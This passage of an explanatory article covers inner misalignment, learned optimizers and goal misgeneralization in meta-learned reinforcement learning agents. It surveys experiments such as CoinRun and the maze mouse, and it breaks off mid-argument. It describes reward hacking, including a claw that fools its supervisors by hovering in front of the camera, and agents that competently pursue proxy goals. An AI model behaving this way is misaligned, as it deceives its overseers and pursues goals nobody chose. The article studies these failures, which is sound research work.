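# Inner misalignment risk in agents meta-learned across generated task distributions

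## Reinforcement learning, generated tasks and the inner alignment question

Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the goal that a trained AI system pursues and the goal that its training rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated mouse on computer-generated mazes and rewarded it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner. The mouse learned to get there reliably, but its behavior in training doesn't reveal whether it was heading for the cheese or the corner, since either goal would have earned the same reward. It may have had no goal, only turning habits that led it to the right place.

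The same uncertainty applies to much more capable agents, whose goals, if they have any, were not written by a programmer. DeepMind has trained agents on very large sets of program-generated games in its XLand environment. Its 2023 Adaptive Agent can learn an unfamiliar task while working on it, with no further training.

### Policies, rewards and episodes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent (here, a program that chooses actions) by trial and error. After each action the agent takes in its environment, a reward function written by the designers turns the outcome into a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each available action a in situation s. A task consists of an environment, its starting positions and its reward function.

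In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), an agent moves up, down, left or right through an 8-by-8 maze that contains a goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gives a reward of +1 and ends the attempt. Every other step gives −0.1, and the attempt ends after 200 steps if the agent has not reached the object. The return is the sum of the rewards over the attempt, so an agent that reaches the object on its sixth step has a return of 0.5 (five steps at −0.1, then +1), one that reaches it on its thirtieth has −1.9, and one that never reaches it has −20. The designers never specify a route, but the step penalty gives shorter routes a higher return.

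Most training methods also discount rewards that arrive late. They multiply a reward that comes t steps into the attempt by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1, and training then pushes up the expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The E stands for an average over the randomness in the environment and in the agent's choices. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) set γ at 0.999 for a platform game whose levels take a skilled player between 50 and 500 steps. At that setting, a coin 500 steps away counts for about 61 per cent as much as a coin within reach.

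The policy is a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. In Brown and Young's experiments, the network takes a 128 by 128 pixel image of the maze and outputs a probability for each of the four moves. The training algorithm lets the agent play, then shifts the weights slightly so that actions that led to better results than expected become more probable, and repeats this over 3 million steps. The designers choose the reward function, the tasks and the form of the network, but the algorithm sets the weights, and the designers get no explanation of how those weights produce the behaviour.

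An agent can also store information outside its weights. Some networks have a memory, a pattern of internal activity that they carry from one step to the next while the weights stay fixed. Cobbe and colleagues needed one for a maze game in which the agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it. Without memory, the agent could not tell a corridor it had already searched from a new one that looked the same. An episode is the stretch of experience that starts with this memory empty and ends when the memory resets. In simple set-ups, an episode is one attempt at one maze.

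### Why a program makes the tasks

The task distribution is the set of tasks an agent trains on and the probability of each. Early work in the field often used a handful of fixed levels, which agents tended to memorize. With procedural generation, designers use a program to make levels instead of making them by hand, so they can create as many different levels as they like and keep some back for testing.

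Cobbe and colleagues measured how many training levels an agent needs to generalize to new ones. They trained agents on different numbers of random mazes, with the same total amount of training for each agent, then tested them on unseen mazes.

| Mazes in the training set | Score on training mazes | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 8,000 | 98.5 | 83.3 |
| 32,000 | 98.6 | 93.1 |
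| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 |

An agent trained on a thousand mazes still does better on those mazes than on new ones, and the gap closes only at 128,000 training mazes. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games, where agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before their scores on new levels caught up. The researchers also trained agents on the same levels in a fixed order. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

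Procedural generation stops an agent from memorizing individual levels, but the agent can still rely on features that all the generated levels share. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) describes agents that overfit "on a higher level", to the distribution of generated levels. The program that generated the mouse's mazes varied the walls but always put the cheese in the same corner, so a policy that simply went to that corner worked in every maze the program could produce.

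If such a policy fails, it will be in deployment, when the agent is used after training and may meet situations that the training distribution did not contain. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave an example on the podcast AXRP. Designers train an agent on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then release it into larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The agent may fail to navigate the larger mazes at all. If it can navigate them, it may go to the exit or to the arrow, and the designers cannot predict which from its behaviour in the small mazes. Mathematical guarantees about a trained system's performance usually assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Hubinger doubts that this holds in practice, if only because the world keeps changing after training stops.

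### Agents that learn how to learn

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent on varied tasks so that it can learn a new task quickly by itself. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook. Every kitchen keeps its pots and spices in different places, and training a robot from scratch in each one would be slow and possibly dangerous. Designers could instead train it across a distribution of kitchens until it can quickly find its way around any similar kitchen. This training involves two learning processes. The outer loop, which is ordinary reinforcement learning, changes the agent's weights slowly over many tasks. In the inner loop, the resulting agent learns quickly within one task. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) proposes a version in which the inner loop does not change the weights. Instead, the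 network receives its own past actions and rewards as input and keeps its memory over several attempts at the same task. One test used a maze whose walls and target stayed the same between attempts, so the best strategy was to search efficiently the first time and go straight to the target afterwards. The trained agent did use what it had found in earlier attempts. The Adaptive Agent belongs to the same memory-based family, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces that family's development from its beginnings.

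In the Adaptive Agent's training, a trial is one attempt at a task, and an episode is a series of trials across which the agent keeps its memory. Duan et al. and Beck et al. reverse the terms, so that a trial contains several episodes, which often causes confusion in this literature.

### Inner and outer alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what follows if training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning roughly that it searches over possible actions or plans and picks the ones that rank highest by some internal standard. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. The standard it uses to rank its options is its inner objective. Designers can write the reward function, but they can't write the inner objective in a comparable way, because the training algorithm selects networks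 by their performance and keeps any inner objective that leads to good performance. Inner alignment is agreement between the inner objective and the training objective, while outer alignment is agreement between the training objective and what the designers intended.

Their example is a maze task in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. A second rule that gives 1 for reaching something red would assign the same reward to everything the agent could do in the training mazes, so no amount of practice on them favours either rule. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, the two rules reward different things, and an agent that is still good at mazes will walk to either the door or a red object.

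### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

Two different faults can lead an agent to do something its designers did not want. One is a misspecified reward, which favors the wrong behavior. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which human supervisors rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the supervisors, so they rewarded it. Gaining high reward by exploiting such a misspecification is called reward hacking.

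In the other case, the agent learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct, a possibility that Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The mouse was correctly rewarded only for getting the cheese, but when Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. The corner was a proxy goal, one that earns the same or nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but diverges from it elsewhere.

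One can usually tell the two faults apart by applying the original reward function to the unwanted behaviour. The supervisors' reward gives the hovering claw a high score, so the reward is at fault. The cheese reward gives the mouse nothing for reaching an empty corner, so the reward was sound and the mouse learned the wrong goal. Designers can correct a misspecified reward by rewriting it, but to correct the mouse they would have to change the mazes, or the kind of network, so that training favours the cheese over the corner. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an agent can also have both faults at once, if the designers specify the goal imperfectly and the agent then generalizes badly from the imperfect version.

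### The worry in four premises

The concern about agents meta-learned across generated tasks rests on four premises.

1. Training on a broad distribution of tasks yields agents that learn and plan internally, instead of relying on a stock of ready-made responses.
2. An agent that learns and plans internally has an internal standard of success, by which it ranks its options.
3. Training leaves that standard underdetermined: several different standards earn the same reward on the training tasks, and not all of them match the intended goal.
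4. The agent's competence carries over into new situations, so that it pursues its standard effectively there, whatever that standard is.

If all four hold, designers could write a sound reward, train an agent on a huge range of tasks, see excellent results, and still release an agent that skilfully pursues a goal none of them chose.

Much of the reasoning about inner misalignment goes back to Hubinger and colleagues, who wrote about learned systems in general but cited the work of Duan and colleagues as a sign that networks can learn optimization procedures. They presented inner misalignment as a possibility. In 2019 they wrote that the conditions that produce learned optimizers were "very poorly understood", and they were confident that the systems of that time did not produce dangerous ones. Ngo and colleagues also leave open how far existing agents without a built-in planner plan towards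 internally represented goals.

Each premise can fail on its own, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. The maze agent of Duan and colleagues learns within an episode, in the sense that it uses what it found earlier, but an agent could do that by following a good search routine, without comparing plans. An agent might also plan in some situations but choose by many local standards that do not add up to a single goal. The training tasks might be varied enough to separate the intended goal from every proxy the network could plausibly learn, in which case the agent's internal standard would be correct. Finally, the agent might lose its competence in new situations along with the intended goal. It might then run into walls and cause accidents, but it could not pursue the wrong goal competently.

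## What it means for a meta-learned agent to contain a learned optimizer

An agent that gets better at an unfamiliar task while its weights stay fixed must have some learning process running inside it. Whether that process is also an optimizer with its own objective depends on how it works and how we define "optimizer".

### The definition and its test cases

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a set of options and scores them by an objective it explicitly represents. A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained network that fits this definition. The definition concerns how a system works, not the results it gets. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer, not the cap, searched through the options.

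Some harder cases show where the line falls.

| System | Searches through options? | Represents an objective? | Optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, the target temperature | No |
| Lookup table | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes, through sequences of moves | Yes, a score for positions | Yes |
| Network that counts payouts | No | No | No |
| Network that tries out estimates and keeps the best fit | Yes | Yes, the size of its errors | Yes |

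A thermostat compares the room with its target and switches the heating on or off by a fixed rule. A lookup table stores one response for every situation and, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, can never be a learned optimizer. A big enough table could in principle play exactly the same chess as an engine, so nobody could tell from their games which was which. The engine is an optimizer, but not a learned one if programmers wrote its search. A network trained on chess would be a learned optimizer if it learned to run something like a tree search.

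A network that updates a belief may or may not contain a learned optimizer. A network can estimate how often a slot machine pays by counting payouts, without comparing options. Another network could reach the same estimate by trying several values and keeping the one that best fits its experience. This second method is a search whose objective is accuracy. That objective gives the network no preference about the state of the world, so a learned optimizer of this kind is not yet an agent with a goal.

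Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, argues that the 2019 definition covers only selection, one of two kinds of optimization. A selection process tries many options and gets feedback on each, and only its final choice matters. A control process takes a single path through the world, and every step has consequences. A guided missile is a control process. It may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by a formula, without searching, so it falls outside the definition even though it is very good at reaching a particular outcome. Demski thinks a powerful controller of this kind could be severely misaligned, though not through planning to deceive anyone. The distinction isn't sharp, because the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as chess programmers do.

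Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer, and that this makes it hard to judge whether a given network is one. They also distinguish learned optimization from meta-optimization, in which the task itself is to produce a good learning algorithm. Lehman (2025) describes a recent example, a system by Oh and colleagues that can create a state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithm. The designers of that system intended to produce an optimizer, whereas the safety concern is about networks that become optimizers because search helps them with some other task.

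### How a network with fixed weights can learn

At each step, a network with memory does two calculations, which Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, write as follows:

output: yₜ = f_w(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

new memory: sₜ = g_w(xₜ, sₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the latest input, which includes the agent's last action and the resulting reward, and s is the memory. The memory changes from step to step, but the weights w stay fixed. Suppose one memory cell goes up by 1 whenever a slot machine pays and another goes up by 1 whenever it doesn't. After ten pulls the cells might hold 7 and 3, and the network can then favour this machine over one that has paid twice in ten pulls. The weights encode the rule for updating the cells, and that rule is a small learning algorithm.

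The network learns that rule through training, so nobody has to program it. Duan and colleagues train the network to maximise its total reward over an episode. Different tasks call for different actions, and the network can identify its task only from what has happened so far. Weights that preserve useful experience in memory therefore earn more reward, and the outer training algorithm shifts the network towards them. The network learns to explore in the same way. Hoppmann and Scholz explain that the objective contains no separate term for exploration, but an agent that explores early can collect more reward later in the episode.

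Duan and colleagues tested their networks on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates. They compared the networks with hand-designed methods, including the Gittins index method, which scores each machine from its record and picks the one with the highest score. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, the trained network collected 6.7 payouts on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins method and 5.0 for random choice. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins method. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins method's choices, it did as well as the original, so the network could implement the better algorithm even though reinforcement learning had not found it.

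Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, describe the algorithm in the memory as "a second, quite separate RL procedure" that can differ in arbitrary ways from the one that trained the weights and that exploits whatever structure the training tasks share. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reviews a later model by Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues, who used such networks to study learning in the brain. Their network learned faster when its environment was more changeable, although nobody had adjusted the outer training algorithm's learning rate to achieve this.

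The network also behaved as if it had a model of its environment in psychologists' two-step task. The first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and the reward depends on the place. If an unlikely transition leads to a reward, a learner that uses the transition probabilities will switch its first choice, because the other choice leads to that place more often, whereas a learner that repeats rewarded choices will not switch. The network's behaviour fitted the first pattern. This suggests that it used a model, but a fixed rule such as "switch after an unlikely transition that was rewarded" could produce the same choices without any forecasting.

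### The Bayes-optimality result

Theory predicts what this kind of training should lead to if it succeeds completely. A Bayes-optimal agent begins with the true probability of each task in the task distribution, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in:

P(task | experience) ∝ P(experience | task) × P(task)

A Bayes-optimal agent takes the action with the highest expected return over the rest of the episode, including the benefit of anything it might learn. No agent can do better on average across the task distribution.

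Mikulik and colleagues tested the prediction on ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting the next toss of a biased coin, and on four bandit tasks with two machines each. All episodes lasted 20 steps. They chose tasks whose optimal solutions they could calculate, and found that the trained networks behaved almost identically to those solutions.

They also compared the internal states of the trained network and the optimal agent. They fitted a map from the network's memory states to the optimal agent's states, and found that the translated states led to almost exactly the same outputs. Translation in the opposite direction was less reliable, probably because the networks kept information that the task didn't require. For example, the optimal coin predictor stores only the number of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state, but a trained network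 may represent the two sequences differently. The match in outputs matters because, on the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memory states that mapped fairly well onto the optimal agent's. A large random network tends to end up in a different state for each sequence of inputs.

The result holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. Mikulik and colleagues warn that one or both conditions may fail in more complex tasks. In Duan and colleagues' experiment, the agent fell short with 50 machines because training did not converge to the best policy the network could represent.

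The optimum is also relative to the training distribution. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in new situations as if it knew exactly how uncertain they were, and is indifferent to risk when the expected return is the same. In its experiments, changing the meta-training procedure produced agents that responded to risk and to gaps in their knowledge. Ordinary meta-training sets an agent's attitudes to risk and uncertainty, which affect what it does, even if the designers never chose them.

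An agent can behave Bayes-optimally without searching. Mikulik and colleagues calculated the Gittins indices for their bandit tasks in advance, so their optimal agent could look up two numbers and choose the machine with the larger one. Outer training may likewise do the heavy computation before the agent starts a task. The paper's result is good evidence that a meta-trained network can track the right information, but it doesn't show whether the network considers alternative plans when it acts.

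### Four doors and three programs

For example, suppose a reward lies behind one of four doors, each equally likely, and stays there for an episode of ten trials. In each trial, the agent opens one door and receives 1 if the reward is there and 0 if not. An agent with no memory can expect 2.5 rewards per episode. The best possible agent tries a new door each time until it finds the reward, then returns to that door in every remaining trial. It collects 10, 9, 8 or 7 rewards depending on how soon it finds the right door, or 8.5 on average.

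At least three different programs would achieve this.

A program with a fixed search order and memory starts at door 1. If a door gives a reward, the program opens it again. Otherwise, it moves to the next door, returning to door 1 after door 4. Its memory holds only the number of the current door. The rule in its weights leads to rewards, but the program has no objective, because nothing in it scores one door higher than another.

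The program's memory holds a table of beliefs, with a probability for each door that starts at 1/4. If the first door it opens is empty, that door's probability drops to 0 and the other three rise to 1/3. The program opens the most probable door, choosing the lowest number in a tie. This rule is stored in its weights. One could call the rule an objective, since it ranks the doors by their chance of holding the reward, and one could call picking the highest of four numbers a very short search. The 2019 definition leaves unclear whether this makes the program an optimizer.

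**An explicit search over plans.** This program keeps the same probabilities, but it also generates possible plans for the remaining trials and adds up the reward it expects from each. With two trials in an episode, "open door 1 twice" would score 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. The program would prefer "open door 1, then stay if it pays and try door 2 if it doesn't", which would score 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. This program is an optimizer under any reading of the definition. Its objective is the total expected reward, and its weights encode the formula for calculating it.

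If all three programs break ties in the same way, they open the same doors in the same order in every training episode. They therefore earn the same reward, and nobody watching these episodes could tell which program was running.

The programs behave differently when the task changes. If the reward moves to another door halfway through an episode, the fixed-order program finds it again within three more doors. The belief table has put all its probability on the old door, so finding that door empty has probability zero under its beliefs, and Bayes' rule cannot update them. The planning program relies on the same beliefs and has the same problem. The fixed-order program, which has no objective, copes best with this change, so robust behaviour is not in itself a sign of a learned optimizer.

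The planning program could also have the wrong goal. Suppose that throughout training a lamp lights up whenever the agent opens the door with the reward. The program could add up lamp flashes instead of rewards and still average 8.5. If someone later moved the lamp to an empty door, the program would find the lamp and keep going back to it. But the fixed-order program would do the same if its rule for staying responded to the lamp, and it has no inner objective, so an agent can competently pursue the wrong thing without being a learned optimizer.

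### Where an objective could be

If a meta-learned agent does have an objective, it could be in one of three places.

The standard could be fixed in the weights, like the planning program's formula. The agent would then apply it in every episode, because clearing the agent's memory doesn't change the weights. If the formula counts lamp flashes, it will keep counting them until further training changes it.

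The agent could also infer its objective from experience. Suppose the doors are coloured, and the red one leads to reward in half of the training episodes and the blue one in the other half. No fixed colour preference would work, so the agent has to discover which colour is rewarded and store the answer in memory until the episode ends. The weights would still contain the method for inferring that answer from experience. If the method is unsound, the agent may pursue the right objective in one episode and the wrong one in the next, so a few successful tests would be weak evidence that the method is sound.

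Finally, the agent could read its objective from a goal input, such as an instruction to open the blue door. Designers can see and change the instruction, but the weights determine how the network interprets it.

An agent can combine a goal in its weights with information in its memory. Its weights might make it pursue anything that raises the reward signal, while its memory records that, today, this means the blue door. Hubinger and colleagues similarly distinguish information about the training objective that enters a network through training from information that enters through its inputs, and suggest that a network may represent the second kind less stably. They also note that training can store facts about the tasks without making them part of the objective. For instance, the planning program's weights contain the belief that all four doors are equally likely, but this belief is not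 part of its goal.

### Whether meta-RL is already the feared case

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that meta-RL, particularly the work of Duan, Wang and their co-authors, came closer to producing learned optimizers than any other existing research. AI safety researchers have since disagreed about how significant that research is. Some saw the work of Wang, Botvinick and colleagues as a warning that learned optimizers might be common and hard to prevent, because a learning algorithm had appeared inside a network without anyone putting it there.

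The main objection is that basic reinforcement learning theory predicts this result. If an agent can't see which machine pays best, the best policy has to depend on what happened on earlier pulls, and any training method that works will find such a policy. The network does the same thing whether we call it learning or responding to observations. A network that searches and one that follows a good rule, such as choosing the machine that has done best lately and occasionally trying another, would both behave this way, so the behaviour isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

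Defenders of the stronger reading reply that the trained networks do more than follow such a crude rule. They cite the model-based behaviour in the two-step task, and they find it hard to imagine an agent escaping mazes quickly and reliably without something that could reasonably be called a search. Mikulik and colleagues' findings support the claim that the networks do more than follow a crude rule, since their networks tracked almost exactly the information that an optimal agent would. But an agent can keep accurate counts without searching over plans, and a good exploration routine could also explain the success in mazes.

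Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. If it includes any process that quickly adapts to new evidence, then every capable meta-RL agent is a learned optimizer. But "learned optimizer" would then be so broad that it also covers a bandit player that updates its estimates, which poses little danger. On the narrower 2019 definition, the objection is right that behaviour on the training tasks can't show whether an agent contains a learned optimizer, and finding out requires looking inside the network.

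In *What is inner alignment?*, alignment researcher Jan Leike emphasizes reward instead of search. In Duan and colleagues' set-up, the agent receives its reward as an input, so it can check at every step whether it is doing well. Leike considers a version in which the agent sees only the results of its actions, not its reward. The designers still calculate a reward at the end of each training episode and use it to adjust the weights, but after training there is none. To do well, the network has to learn which observations go with reward, so in effect it must carry its own version of the reward function. Leike calls the agent inner misaligned if that version does not match the desired reward function on the tasks it meets after training.

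His example is a bandit whose machines return a list of numbers o instead of a payout. The hidden reward is r = f(o), where f stays the same throughout, so the network has to learn an approximation of f. If the machines later produce numbers unlike those in training, the approximation may be poor. In that case, the agent will skilfully look for the machine that scores highest on the approximation rather than on f.

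This definition is easier to apply to meta-RL than the 2019 one because it does not require a search over plans. It would arguably cover the fixed-order program that stays wherever the lamp lights up. It also explains why the bandit experiments of Duan and colleagues are a mild case. An agent that receives the true reward at every step can notice when a door stops giving reward, but an agent that relies on its own version of the reward has nothing to check that version against.

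The same reasoning applies to transformers, the networks behind large language models, which can use earlier parts of their input while their weights stay fixed. A user can give a language model a few worked examples of a new task, and the model has to infer from them what the user wants. If designers have used reinforcement learning to make the model better at following such examples, Leike treats this as a meta-RL problem without rewards. The model might misunderstand the examples and then plan well for the wrong task.

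Leike proposes retraining the agent on the new tasks, using a reward function that the designers trust there. This would turn inner alignment into the problem of evaluating an agent's behaviour correctly, which designers have to solve anyway. They would also have to notice when the tasks have changed and, where mistakes could be serious, keep the agent from doing harm before the retraining takes effect. The agent can itself cause the tasks to change. In Leike's example, a model that plays board games with people drives some of them away with abusive language, and those who remain prefer different games, whose rules it may misread.

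## Goal misgeneralization: competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation keeps the skills it learned in training but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. An agent can fail this way without searching over plans or storing an objective. Two papers from 2022 used this term, defined it by the agent's behaviour alone, and demonstrated the failure in trained systems.

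### Two definitions

Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, a reinforcement learning agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of a goal than the output of a fixed set of responses. To check the second condition, they compare these two explanations of the path τ that the agent followed.

One explanation is that something with a goal produced the path. For every reward function R on a list of candidates, they ask how likely something pursuing R would be to take this path. They then average the answers, weighting each candidate by its prior probability η(R). This average is the agent mixture:

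p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

The other explanation is that the path was produced by a "device", a table that links each observation to a response. The device mixture, p_dev(τ), is the same kind of average over possible tables. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

Langosco and colleagues tried this on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The candidate goals were squares in the grid, and the devices responded only to the kind of square in front of them. Lower numbers in the two middle columns mean a better fit.

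| Scripted path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, direct path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, direct path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goal in its usual place, mostly random moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, direct path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The agent's path to the goal's old location looks as purposeful as its paths to the real goal, but the agent gets no reward for taking it. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that choosing a sensible prior over goals is hard. For their video-game experiments, they instead proposed a plausible proxy goal for each game and compared the agent's behaviour with it.

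Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learned system, with or without rewards. A system is capable of a task if developers could quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They call their account of capability provisional.

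In one of their examples, which involves no neural network, a booking assistant looks for three weights that explain a customer's past choices of flight. Her true weights are −5 for each stop, −3 for flying at night and −1 for each unit of cost. On both past occasions she took the only non-stop flight, which happened to be at night. Weights of −5, +2 and +1 explain those choices equally well, and an assistant that settles on them will book her expensive night flights. In another example, a language model was given ten worked sums, each with two unknowns. When a user then asked it to add 6 and 2, it first asked for the value of 6.

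Neither definition covers plain incompetence, which is usually less dangerous than goal misgeneralization because an agent that retains its skills can use them to reach much worse situations. The definitions also exclude reward hacking, because a reward hacker still scores highly on its training reward.

Goal misgeneralization also does not require a learned optimizer. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate one, and Shah and colleagues do not require the system to represent its goal internally. Conversely, a learned optimizer could have the right objective and still pursue it by means its designers would reject. The networks in Langosco and colleagues' game experiments have no memory, so they cannot learn within an episode. Their results show that agents can behave as if they had the wrong goal, but are not evidence for or against the other two claims about meta-learned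 agents.

### Past the coin and through the wall

CoinRun is a platform game with generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, the agent still made its way competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

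An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers estimated how often their agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. The agent missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, which suggests that the coin had some influence on its behavior. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

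Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) also replicated the CoinRun result, using 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, against 55.50 per cent for a script that only moved and jumped to the right. They think the agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The paper promotes a proprietary method from Aligned AI, where two of its authors work, but the figures for the standard agent do not depend on that method. The basic CoinRun result is therefore well replicated. Its sensitivity to the training levels is too, since both 2022 papers found that varying the coin's position in training greatly reduces the failure.

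"Run right" and "go to the wall" are different goals that produce the same behaviour in training. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues examined the critic that their training method produces alongside the actor. The actor chooses actions, while the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses this estimate to judge the actor's choices. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

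The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. But the agent went through and continued right all 114 times it reached the wall. If the actor had been seeking the states with the highest estimates, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

The actor and the critic had thus learned different proxies from the same reward. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour, even though the critic is the part of the system most like a stored measure of success. The result also counts against assuming that a trained agent must have a single goal somewhere in its weights.

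### Corners, colours and keys

The mouse that learned to go to the upper right corner comes from the same experiments. It still favoured the corner when Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner during training, so a proxy can survive training without matching the reward perfectly. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) also found goal misgeneralization in generated grid-worlds under standard training, and tested a training method meant to prevent it.

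In a second maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on position. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem). Whether this was the wrong goal depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow objects, because the training reward was the same for both.

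Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They first found a flaw in the original set-up. Shrinking the image before showing it to the agent made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

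When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. The researchers suggest that this difference comes from how the network receives colour. It receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid. An agent that learned to spot the yellow line through the green grid can also spot a green line, while one that relied on the red grid can't, so it goes to the yellow gem. What looks to a person like a preference for colour or shape may therefore depend on which grid the agent used. This explains only part of the pattern. In a simplified version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line explained about 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

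Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, using the same procedure and varying only the random seed. Most navigated well, but the seed alone was enough to change what they pursued. Exactly one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing a handful of agents would probably have missed it.

Later work also suggests that the preference for colour is not general. Brown and Young tested their maze agents on many pairs of objects and found that shape tended to guide the agents' choices more than colour did. Their images and training differed from those of the 2022 experiment, so both results can be right, but neither reliably predicts what a new agent will prefer.

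In Keys and Chests, the proxy, collecting keys, is a means to the intended goal of opening chests. The agent collects keys in a maze and earns reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained it on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce, then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and fetching them delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

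Shah and colleagues produced a similar failure by testing an agent on longer episodes than it was trained on. In their grid-world, the agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. A shield destroys the monster that hits it. They trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are nearly always around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The training data contained evidence against this habit, since the agent received reward for apples and never for picking up a shield. But always putting shields first worked well enough in 25 steps that training didn't remove the habit. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

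### Why training favours proxies

Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and the intended goal must have a proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) names too little variety in training as a possible cause. These claims are compatible because training can be varied in one respect and uniform in another. The mouse trained in mazes whose walls varied but whose cheese stayed in the same place. If the walls had also been fixed, it might have memorized a route and been unable to navigate other mazes.

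These conditions make a wrong goal possible but don't explain why training would produce it instead of the intended one. Langosco and colleagues suggest two reasons.

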